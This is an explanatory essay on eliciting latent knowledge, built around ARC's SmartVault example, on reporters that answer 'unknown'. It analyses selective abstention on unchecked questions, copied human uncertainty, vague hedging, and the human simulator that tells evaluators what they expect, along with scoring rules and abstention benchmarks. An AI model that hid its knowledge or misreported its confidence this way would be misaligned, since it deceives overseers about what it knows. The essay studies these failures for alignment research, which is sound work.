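# When AI reporters answer "unknown": constant and selective abstention in eliciting latent knowledge

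## The reporter, the questions people can check, and the answer "unknown"

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on making powerful AI systems do what people intend. ARC later summarized the goal roughly as training a model to answer a plain question correctly whenever the question has one clear answer and the model knows it.

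The usual proposal is to train a separate component, a reporter, to answer questions about what the system has worked out. It seems reasonable to let the reporter answer "unknown", since nobody knows everything. But the reporter could then avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering "unknown" every time, or only where people cannot check the answer.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues base their discussion on an invented building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them instead. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People judge the forecast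 videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure runs whichever actions lead to the best-looking forecast.

A person can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too complicated, so the person must rely mostly on the video. A plan can produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe, for instance by swapping in a fake or interfering with the camera. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens, and the human judge gives the theft a good rating. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding them, but they want a method that still works when plans can fool every sensor people have thought to install.

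The predictor has information about the tampering that the person lacks. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it, something in its computation must represent the photograph on the lens, because otherwise the forecast would have been different. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria include a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps make the predictions correct. Borderline cases are open to argument, but the photograph on the lens is a clear case.

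The reporter is a second output, or "head", on the same network, used to access that knowledge. It shares the part of the computation that works out what is going on, and it answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, the operator could reject a plan based on a "no" alone, without understanding how the plan works.

### Two reporters with the same score

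To train a reporter, people need questions they can already answer. The baseline strategy of Christiano and colleagues gets these by putting a weak AI in charge of the actuators, so that people can tell everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that are obvious to the people watching. They label the cases they are very confident about, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The hope is that the reporter will then also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow. This is plausible because the predictor already has a model of the situation, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to read the answer off that model.

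A reporter that does so is a direct translator. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at each position in space, while people think in terms like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the position that holds the diamond and looks up which human category that position falls under. The human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and computes what a person who saw these would conclude.

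The trainers chose training cases in which the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). The data therefore doesn't favour either one. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think it might be possible, with enough care, to collect a billion labelled examples without a single error, but the two reporters would still have the same loss.

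Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned both halves of this argument into theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent that training produces is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but fallible elsewhere, a method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. This second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not estimate how often training would go wrong.

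The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals sent in by outsiders, illustrates the difference between the reporters with two worlds. In both, the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal. In the first world the diamond is there, but in the second someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator works from the video, which is the same in both worlds, so it answers "yes" both times. The direct translator works from the predictor's state, which differs between the worlds, and answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. The reporters' answers differ only in the second world, which the baseline training set cannot contain because the human labelers would have labeled it incorrectly.

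A checked question is one whose answer the trainers can establish and score. If they cannot establish the answer, the question is unchecked, and no score depends on the truth. An unchecked question can still have a definite answer. In the discussion of its report, ARC pointed out that it is easy to construct cases where the diamond has clearly stayed or clearly gone, but no sequence of human actions would reveal which. People may also have the relevant data but be unable to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera feed and laser range measurements to a human. The human receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may have a much better idea of an object's size and distance. Better tools can turn an unchecked question into a checked one. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit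 of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle's telescope showed that their prediction was off by about a degree.

### Allowing "unknown"

In the SmartVault examples, the reporter answers "yes" or "no". Friedl and colleagues likewise define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. By that definition, a predictor should answer "yes" whether it assigns a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent to the diamond being in the vault. An operator would want to know which, and the simplest way to tell them is to allow a third answer, "unknown".

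Even a very powerful predictor will sometimes need to answer "unknown". Christiano and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, whose contents an AI may have no practical way to work out. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes. An agent with limited knowledge can always be honest but can't always be truthful. There is also some evidence that current systems have the self-knowledge this requires. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and that larger models do this better.

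The 2021 report comes closest to allowing "unknown" when it discusses explanations. When events go beyond human understanding, Christiano and colleagues would accept an answer like "Something beyond my ken has happened". The reporter must still say that the diamond is gone, even if it doesn't say how it vanished.

Researchers who study language models call this kind of answer abstention, a term they use broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as the refusal to answer a query, including refusals on grounds of harm. For a reporter, the useful sense is the narrower one of answering "unknown" or "I don't know" instead of giving a substantive answer. People react differently to such answers. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, one participant said that "I don't know" was already half of what they were looking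 for. Another said that they would use Google if the tool kept saying it.

Neither user could tell from the words alone whether the system contained the answer. A benchmark can have the same limit. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain on questions that have no answer, and it uses a second language model to judge whether a response counts as an abstention. The judge's instructions give it the question and the response, which is enough to detect an "I don't know" but not to show what the first model had worked out before responding.

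"Unknown" is hard to refute because it is a claim about the predictor. Anyone who can get into the vault can check whether the diamond is there. To refute "unknown", someone would have to show that the predictor's internal state settles the question, but the trainers were using the reporter to find out what that state contains. They can at least penalize the reporter for failing to answer a checked question, but if the question is unchecked, they have no correct answer to compare with "unknown".

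"Unknown" is also a crude way to report a probability. A probability here is someone's degree of confidence given their evidence, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly so), so a person and the predictor can assign different probabilities to the same claim about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine a plan that repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which happens to be a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor models the mechanism and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. A person notices the memory access but sees no significance in it, and puts the chance at 1 per cent.

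A reporter is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is safe under each of 200 plans, the diamond should be safe under about 180 of them. Calibration alone doesn't make a reporter useful. If nine plans in ten are safe, a reporter that answers "90 per cent" for every plan is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Trainers can also measure calibration only on checked questions, because they need to know whether the reporter was right.

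Coverage is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer. A reporter that always answers "unknown" makes no false statements but has zero coverage, so a low error count means little unless the coverage is also known.

### What "unknown" costs the operator

When the reporter says "unknown", the operator still has to decide what to do with the plan. In an invented example, the search finds 1,000 plans, and every forecast video shows the diamond in its place. The diamond really is safe in 900 of the plans, and the video is deceptive in the other 100. People can follow 300 of the plans by themselves, and all 300 are safe because people have already rejected any plan with tampering they could recognise.

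We compare four reporters. The first is a direct translator whose predictor is unsure about 50 plans (40 safe, 10 unsafe) and right about the rest. The second practises constant abstention, which means it always says "unknown". The third practises selective abstention. It answers about the 300 plans that people can follow and says "unknown" about the others, even though the predictor's state determines the answers. The term "selective abstention" describes a pattern of answers and doesn't imply intention. The fourth is a human simulator that can say only "yes" or "no", and it says "yes" about every plan because every video looks fine.

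| Reporter | Coverage | Plans allowed if "unknown" means reject | Plans allowed if "unknown" means accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, unsure of 50 plans | 95% | 860, none bad | 910, 10 bad |
| Constant abstention | 0% | none | 1,000, 100 bad |
| Selective abstention | 30% | 300, none bad | 1,000, 100 bad |
| Human simulator, "yes" or "no" only | 100% | 1,000, 100 bad | 1,000, 100 bad |

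A reporter that always answers "unknown" doesn't help the operator. If the operator rejects every plan that gets an "unknown", the vault never acts, which leaves the diamond unprotected when robbers come. If the operator accepts every such plan, the video is the only safeguard, as it was before there was a reporter. The outcome is then the same as with the human simulator, although the human simulator gives a hundred false answers and the constant abstainer gives none. The real danger is probably greater than 100 in 1,000, because the SmartVault searches for the plan with the best-looking forecast rather than picking plans at random, and a doctored video can look as good as a genuine one.

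Selective abstention is easier to mistake for good behaviour. An operator who rejects every plan on which the reporter answers "unknown" still gets 300 safe plans, and every other answer the reporter gives is correct. But people could have approved those 300 plans without the reporter. The 600 safe plans that the operator gives up are the ones that required a sophisticated system. Christiano and colleagues grant that people could stay out of trouble by never running plans they cannot follow, but they worry that such plans may work so well that somebody will run them anyway.

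An operator can sometimes reject every plan that gets an "unknown" and lose very little. The operator needs only one good plan at a time, and of the 1,000 plans, the direct translator answers "unknown" for just 50 and gives a well-founded "yes" for 860 others. Coverage matters most for the 700 plans that people cannot judge for themselves. The direct translator answers for 650 of these, and the selective abstainer answers for none. Passing each "unknown" to a human reviewer would not help with these plans, because the reviewer would have the same video, which is not enough to judge them.

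## When "unknown" is honest and when it is not

To interpret an "unknown", an operator must know how unsure the predictor has to be before the reporter says it. Suppose the people who run the SmartVault set and announce a threshold of 80 per cent. The reporter abstains honestly if it says "unknown" exactly when the predictor's confidence in its best answer is below that threshold.

Let P(a) be the probability that the predictor assigns to answer a, given everything it has computed. Let a* be the answer with the highest probability, and let t be the threshold. An honest reporter answers a* if P(a*) ≥ t, and "unknown" if P(a*) < t. With t at 80 per cent, it must answer a* when P(a*) is 95 per cent and "unknown" when P(a*) is 60 per cent.

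If a question has n possible answers, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/n. For a yes-or-no question that is 50 per cent, so a threshold of 50 per cent or lower would never produce an "unknown". Questions with more possible answers can produce an "unknown" even when the predictor knows a lot. Suppose the predictor is certain that the diamond has left the vault but assigns equal probability to five hiding places. An honest reporter answers "no" if the operator asks whether the diamond is in the vault, and "unknown" if asked where it is. An operator who asked only the second question might wrongly conclude that the predictor knew nothing about the theft.

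People also have to set the threshold in advance. A reporter that chose its own threshold could require 99.9 per cent confidence and answer "unknown" to almost everything without breaking its rule. With a known threshold of 80 per cent, the operator can infer from an honest "unknown" to a yes-or-no question that the predictor's probability of "yes" is between 20 and 80 per cent.

### Four departures from honest abstention

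A reporter that practises constant abstention says "unknown" to every question. An honest reporter would also say "unknown" when the predictor is unsure, so a single "unknown" isn't enough to tell the two apart. We have to check whether the reporter says it only when the predictor is unsure.

In selective abstention, the reporter behaves honestly on questions the trainers can check but answers "unknown" on the others, even when the predictor's confidence is far above the threshold.

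A reporter can also copy its abstentions from people. It says "unknown" whenever a person with the available evidence would be unsure, and otherwise gives the answer that person would give. A human simulator does this once its trainers allow "unknown" as a third answer.

A reporter can also avoid answering without saying "unknown", by hedging vaguely. "The diamond appears secure, although several factors could affect this" sounds like an answer and might count towards coverage, but it fits any outcome. If the reporter states probabilities instead, trainers can test their calibration on questions whose answers they have checked.

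### Who is sure, and what each reporter says

The person and the model each count as sure if they are at least 80 per cent confident in some answer and unsure otherwise, which gives four combinations.

The person and the model are both sure what happened when a robber carries the diamond out in full view of the camera. In the earlier example of the plan that keeps accessing one memory location, the person is sure about tampering but the model is not. Suppose instead that the lights fail for a minute while the actuators are moving. The person cannot tell what happened in the dark, but the model has tracked the diamond throughout. Neither the person nor the model is sure what an encrypted message says.

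| Person | Model | Honest abstention | Constant abstention | Selective abstention | Copied abstention | Vague hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | Model's answer | "Unknown" | Model's answer if checked, otherwise "unknown" | Person's answer | Hedge |
| Sure | Unsure | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | Person's answer | Hedge |
| Unsure | Sure | Model's answer | "Unknown" | Model's answer if checked, otherwise "unknown" | "Unknown" | Hedge |
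| Unsure | Unsure | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | Hedge |

A question is discordant if the person is sure of the answer and the model is not, or the reverse. Honest abstention and copied abstention give opposite patterns on discordant questions, so these questions could serve as a test. Questions on which neither the person nor the model is sure reveal very little, because every reporter except the hedger says "unknown".

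The copying reporter and the honest reporter can both be sure and still disagree. In the case of the photograph taped to the lens, the copying reporter answers "yes" and the honest reporter answers "no", so counting "unknown" answers would not detect the copying reporter.

### The same answers for different reasons

Selective and copied abstention can produce identical answers. People can follow 300 of the 1,000 plans from the previous section. Suppose they give each of the other 700 only a 60 per cent chance of being safe, however good the video looks, because they cannot follow those plans. A reporter that copies them answers "yes" to 300 plans and "unknown" to 700. A selective abstainer gives the same 1,000 answers if those 300 plans are the only ones the trainers can check.

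Suppose people come to trust the forecast videos and feel sure about all 1,000 plans. The copying reporter gives the answer a person would give, so it says "yes" every time, including about the 100 plans that lose the diamond. The selective abstainer's answers depend on what the trainers can score, and they stay the same because the trainers still cannot check the 700 plans.

A selective abstainer can also answer questions to which a reporter that copies the observers would say "unknown". In one training strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. The labels let the trainers check questions that the observers are unsure about, so a selective abstainer would answer them.

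The reporter could, however, copy the views of someone more able than an ordinary observer. In response to a strategy they propose, Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that draws the best inferences it can within the human picture of the world. It would check for every trick a human operator might have thought of and miss only tampering that relies on something no human understands. If this reporter also copied uncertainty, its "unknown" answers would match the doubts of a very able person and look much more like honest abstention.

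### Two standards of honesty

ARC's problem statement applies to individual answers, and says the trained model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues list several signs of such knowledge. A feature of the model's computation should track the fact, and the fact should matter to the model's original task. The question should be plainly about something in the outside world with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the two answers should be very different. The AI should also understand how people talk about the subject, and should answer correctly when people can work out the truth and training rewards correct answers.

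Together, these conditions are meant to make a convincing case, but Christiano and colleagues don't claim that each is necessary. They leave the final decision to human judgement, because the training methods they examined fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four general requirements for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. Roughly, the state should be right about things the model can be expected to know (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and help produce the output (use). A state can meet these requirements to different degrees, so some predictors will only partly believe that the diamond is gone. Because ARC's standard covers only what a predictor "unambiguously" knows, it doesn't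 count "unknown" as a failure when their reporters give that answer.

Suppose the predictor clearly knows that the diamond is gone, but the reporter answers "unknown". "No" would be a better answer because the operator could then reject the plan, so the reporter has failed under the problem statement. But Christiano and colleagues use a narrower test when they explain how a critic can defeat a proposed training method. The critic has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew that the answer was wrong. "Unknown" is at most wrong about the predictor, not the diamond, and the errors that Christiano and colleagues have in mind usually concern concrete things in the world. A reporter could therefore avoid failing the narrower test by abstaining, so the comparison with a better answer is the right test for "unknown".

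Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if and only if no other possible value is more probable according to the agent's own model. For the question about the diamond, the possible values are "yes" and "no". "Unknown" isn't one of them, so a reporter that knows the answer and abstains is not being honest.

But by the same definition, a reporter that says "unknown" because it doesn't know isn't honest either. To answer honestly about an encrypted message, it would have to name the text it considered most probable, even if that text had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. The definition therefore rules out selective abstention but doesn't distinguish it from abstention due to real ignorance. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues likewise concerns agents that always name a value. They preferred plain assertions to stated probabilities because assertions are conceptually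 clearer and closer to the way language models talk to people.

Friedl and colleagues do, however, list other ways to interpret a question put to someone who is unsure. They read it as "What is your best guess?", but it might also mean "Is there a value that you believe to be the right one?", and they accept that their definition of honesty would have to change to fit that reading. If believing a value means giving it a probability of at least t, the changed definition is the threshold rule. A reporter with no value that reaches the threshold has to answer "unknown", meaning that there is no value it believes to be the right one. When t is 1/n or lower, the rule never produces an "unknown" and reduces to their original definition.

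### A predictor at 70 per cent

If the predictor is 70 per cent confident that the diamond is safe, the honest answer is "unknown" at a threshold of 80 per cent and "yes" at a threshold of 60 per cent. The definition of Friedl and colleagues makes "yes" the honest answer. ARC's standard probably permits both answers, since a predictor at 70 per cent doesn't unambiguously know that either answer is worse.

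Christiano and colleagues meet a similar difficulty when they sketch a forgiving way to score answers, which penalizes an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. They ask whether, if the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10 per cent chance did worse than one that gave it 90 per cent. A single outcome isn't enough to tell, because unlikely things happen.

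Their solution is to have the predictor generate specific possible situations and the reporter answer about one at a time. In each situation the diamond is either there or gone, so the reporter can say "yes" or "no". If it says "yes" in 70 situations out of 100, the operator learns that the probability is about 70 per cent. The reporter then doesn't need "unknown" to express the predictor's ordinary uncertainty. If it answered "unknown" about a single situation, it would be abstaining even though the predictor had already fixed the diamond's position. But the method requires a predictor that can represent the possibilities separately.

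### An inference the model has not drawn

A predictor may have all the information needed for an answer without having combined it. Suppose the operator asks whether anyone was alone with the diamond. The predictor has the guards' timetable and the log of the vault's doors, which together show that one guard was alone with the diamond for an hour, but it never had to combine them to forecast the video.

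Under the threshold rule, "unknown" is honest here, because model uncertainty depends on what the predictor has computed. ARC's conditions also support this answer, because if the predictor never combined the two records, its computation may have no feature that tracks the fact. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use also excludes information that plays no part in the model's output. Friedl and colleagues, however, assume that every agent uses its model of the world as well as possible. In their framework the predictor has already drawn the inference, so it should give the answer.

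It would be odd to excuse a reporter for answering "unknown" when its predictor was one easy step away from the answer, or to demand that it spend years of computation breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues require the model with its reporter to run in about the same time as the original model, which leaves room for a few extra steps but not for codebreaking. Operators could also announce an allowance for extra computation along with the threshold. "Unknown" would then mean that the predictor's confidence was still below the threshold after using that allowance.

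### Questions that fit the model badly

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. They acknowledge that the honest answer is unclear when a question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. "Unknown" is often not the natural reply to such a question.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world only as constantly changing physical fields. A person asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI's model may contain no single object that corresponds to the chair, but it should still say "yes", because the chair stayed where it was and that is why it looks the same. If someone had secretly swapped it for a lookalike, "yes" would be plainly wrong. If someone had replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was the same chair, but it would still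 be wrong to say that nothing had happened to it.

In a harder example, the people asking believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, but the AI knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, the AI should say that there was no miasma. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as a serious objection to a training method, because the human idea is too vague to have a clear right answer.

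"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defines "narrow" elicitation as covering only questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is going on. It argues that narrow answers might be enough for safety, because AI systems that keep people safe can leave the difficult questions to wiser people later. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. By the same reasoning, an operator could treat "unknown" as bad news whenever the question is whether people are safe.

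Outside the narrow range, "unknown" can give a false impression. An AI that has assembled a strawberry atom by atom may know exactly where each atom is, leaving only the meaning of "strawberry" in doubt. "That depends on what you count as a strawberry" would be more accurate than "unknown". The reporter should still be able to say that the object didn't grow on a plant.

Christiano and colleagues also accept "by chance" as an explanation when the real cause is beyond human understanding. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number. People have no explanation for such choices beyond randomness, so the AI may call it random. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produced the answer, the AI must not say that he learned it at school.

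Under the threshold rule, a reporter that answered "unknown" about the cause of the "7" would be abstaining although the predictor knew. ARC's standard allows it to leave the cause out, as long as it doesn't endorse a familiar but false explanation. Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation therefore cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, and they hope to deal with such subtle manipulation by other means. If the allowance also covered whether the diamond is still there, a selective abstainer could answer "unknown" to every question that people cannot check.

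### Lying, deceiving and withholding

A reporter that answers "unknown" when the predictor is sure deprives the operator of an answer. Whether it also lies depends partly on what people have agreed "unknown" means. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. Leaving something unsaid is not a lie under this definition, but silence can be one if people have agreed beforehand what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and didn't raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

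If people have announced that "unknown" means confidence below 80 per cent, a reporter that gives this answer when the predictor is 99 per cent confident is making a false claim about the predictor. If they have agreed that it means only "no answer", like "pass" in a quiz, the reporter is withholding information but has said nothing false. A reporter that sometimes has to withhold information, such as the code for the vault door, could have a separate reply for that, so that "unknown" kept its meaning.

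Philosophers also disagree about how insincere a lie must be. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, counts a statement as insincere if the speaker believes it is false or doesn't believe it is true. The difference matters for copied abstention because a reporter that works out only what a person would think may contain nothing that represents the predictor's confidence. It would then believe neither that its "unknown" is true nor that it is false. It could meet Carson's condition for insincerity without meeting the traditional one, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false.

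Carson roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. A feigned "unknown" can make the operator falsely believe that the predictor is unsure. Whether it also deceives the operator about the diamond is more disputed. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to prevent someone from gaining a true belief, for instance by hiding the part of a newspaper that reports an earthquake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out the reply that this only keeps a person "in the dark", which is different from giving them a false belief, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga.

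*Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark* (Fallis, 2020) argues that keeping someone in the dark about a fact is intentionally causing them, by any means, to lack a true belief about it. Fallis extends this to degrees of belief, which applies to the SmartVault. In the example of the 1,000 plans, 900 were safe, so an operator who has seen only a good-looking video might be 90 per cent confident that the diamond will be safe. If the predictor knows that the plan is one of the bad ones, "no" would bring that confidence close to zero, whereas "unknown" might leave it near 90 per cent. The video has given the operator a false belief, and the reporter has not corrected it. Chisholm and Feehan count that as deception too, and it is a stronger case than the hidden newspaper.

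Vague hedging is closer to what philosophers call paltering, which is misleading someone with a true statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A reporter's answer that "several factors could affect this" can mislead an operator in the same way.

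Most of these definitions require an intention, and a trained reporter may not have one. Chisholm and Feehan allow for unintentional deception, and one broad definition of lying covers behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Even that definition fits selective abstention imperfectly, because if training preserved the habit of saying "unknown" because it avoided penalties, its function is arguably to avoid penalties, and the operator's ignorance is a side effect. It is safer to say that the reporter has misreported the predictor's confidence, which can be true whether or not the reporter intends anything.

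## When scoring makes constant "unknown" the best strategy

Training can encourage or discourage "unknown" answers from a reporter when the predictor is sure, depending on how many points "unknown" earns compared with a right or a wrong answer. For checked questions, a short formula gives the best strategy.

### How the scores set the threshold

Trainers give 1 point for a right answer, take away L points for a wrong one and give s points for "unknown". If the predictor has confidence p in its best answer, the reporter can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving that answer, which is the same as p(1 + L) − L. "Unknown" earns s points whatever the truth is. Answering is therefore better when

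p > (s + L)/(1 + L).

With s = 0 and L = 1, the reporter should answer when the predictor is more than 50 per cent confident. With L = 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. To get the 80 per cent threshold that the SmartVault's operators announced, trainers would set L at 4. The reporter would then lose half a point on average by answering when the predictor is 70 per cent confident, and gain half a point when it is 90 per cent confident.

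The threshold depends only on where the score for "unknown" lies between the scores for a wrong answer and a right one. With L = 9 and s = 0, the score for "unknown" is nine tenths of the way from the score for a wrong answer (−9) to the score for a right one (1). To avoid negative scores, trainers could give 0 for a wrong answer, 0.9 for "unknown" and 1 for a right answer, and the threshold would still be 90 per cent.

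C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, when the program may also decline to classify a case. A machine that sorts letters, for example, could put an illegible envelope aside for a clerk. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call L/(1 + L), the formula above with s = 0, "Chow's threshold".

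Constant abstention is the best strategy if "unknown" earns more than a right answer, but trainers are unlikely to make that mistake. They are more likely to set a confidence threshold that the predictor never reaches. If L is 9 and the predictor is never more than 85 per cent confident, an honest reporter says "unknown" every time.

Constant "unknown" can also be the best strategy for a reporter that cannot tell its strong questions from its weak ones. Suppose the predictor has calibrated confidence of 99 per cent on half the questions and 41 per cent on the other half. With L = 9, a reporter that answers only the first half earns 0.9 points on average for each of those questions. A reporter that cannot tell the halves apart is right 70 per cent of the time if it answers everything, and loses 2 points per question on average. It does better by saying "unknown" to everything, including the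 questions on which the predictor is almost certain.

### ARC's forgiving loss

Christiano and colleagues sketch a more lenient way to score answers. Rewarding a reporter for matching human answers exactly encourages it to copy arbitrary features of those answers, which favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues would instead generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and assign a loss of 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. They expect that if the data are close to perfect, no alternative will be unambiguously better than an honest answer.

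How well a reporter does by always saying "unknown" depends on the judges. Suppose the diamond is in the vault and the alternative answer is "yes". Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure as penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong. "Unknown" makes no false claim about the diamond, so judges who follow this description would give it a loss of 0 every time. It would score as well as a right answer, which puts the threshold at 100 per cent. Answering could at best tie with abstaining, and the direct translator would probably do slightly worse, because both it and the judges would sometimes be wrong.

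Judges who compare the two answers directly might decide that "unknown" is clearly worse than "yes" when the diamond is plainly there. If "unknown" is always compared with the right answer, it then has a loss of 1, the same as "no". This rules out constant abstention, but it also penalizes honest abstention. The threshold drops to zero, so a reporter does better to guess even when its predictor has no information about the answer.

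The procedure leaves the choice of alternative open, so trainers could choose alternatives that set a threshold in between. Suppose judges rank a right answer above "unknown" and "unknown" above a wrong answer, and the alternative is the right answer one time in five and "unknown" the other four times. A wrong answer loses every comparison, so its loss is 1. "Unknown" loses only to the right answer, so its average loss is 0.2. A reporter with confidence p in its answer expects a loss of 1 − p from giving it, so answering is better than "unknown" when p is above 80 per cent.

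If the reporter answers about one specific situation at a time, as in the earlier example of the predictor at 70 per cent, an honest reporter would rarely need to abstain. Trainers could then treat every "unknown" as wrong and would rarely penalise an honest answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models already treat "I don't know" as wrong, even when the model really is uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models keep stating plausible falsehoods. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so L and s are both zero, and so is the threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never a best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. If two models differ only in that one admits uncertainty and the other guesses,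 the one that guesses scores higher.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

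"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a confidence target t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold formula with s = 0, solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. For 75 per cent it should be 3, although the paper prints 2. Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in a similar way.

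Stating the target matters because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A cautious model does well under a heavy penalty and badly under a light one, but it can adjust and do well under both if the instructions include the penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for this adjustment by comparing models' accuracy and error rates across targets. The same check would expose constant abstention, because a model should answer more questions as the target falls, and all of them at a target of zero. A model that still says "I don't know" at zero has not followed the instructions, even though it has made no errors.

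Kalai and colleagues point out that an error-free model is easy to build, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. They can set that model aside when they discuss pretraining, when a language model learns to imitate a large body of text, because such a model would imitate the text very poorly. A reporter has no comparable task besides answering questions, so only its scoring can lead it to answer anything other than "unknown".

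If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, training on them should make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* found this pattern in models from 2025 and earlier. It used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is not given. It mainly measured how often a model abstained when it should. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning scored 24 per cent lower on average than the models they came from. Their scores also dropped in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

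The benchmark's researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of models with a saved version from each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. When the researchers let a reasoning model reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. It often expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. The researchers suspect that the reward favours definite answers, but they compared existing models and did not vary the reward.

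### Training with three rewards

Experiments that vary the reward test this more directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with L = 1 and s = 0. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. The model produced a group of responses to each question, and training compared each response with the group's average. If a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, so training favors neither, whereas a reward with three levels scores "I don't know" higher.

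On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, Llama with access to retrieved documents initially answered 48.8 per cent of questions correctly and 43.5 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. After training with three rewards, it was right on 56.6 per cent and wrong on 19.4 per cent, and it abstained on 24 per cent. When training gave −1 for everything except a right answer, the model was right slightly more often, on 60.3 per cent, but it was wrong on 39.5 per cent and almost never abstained. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three rewards abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

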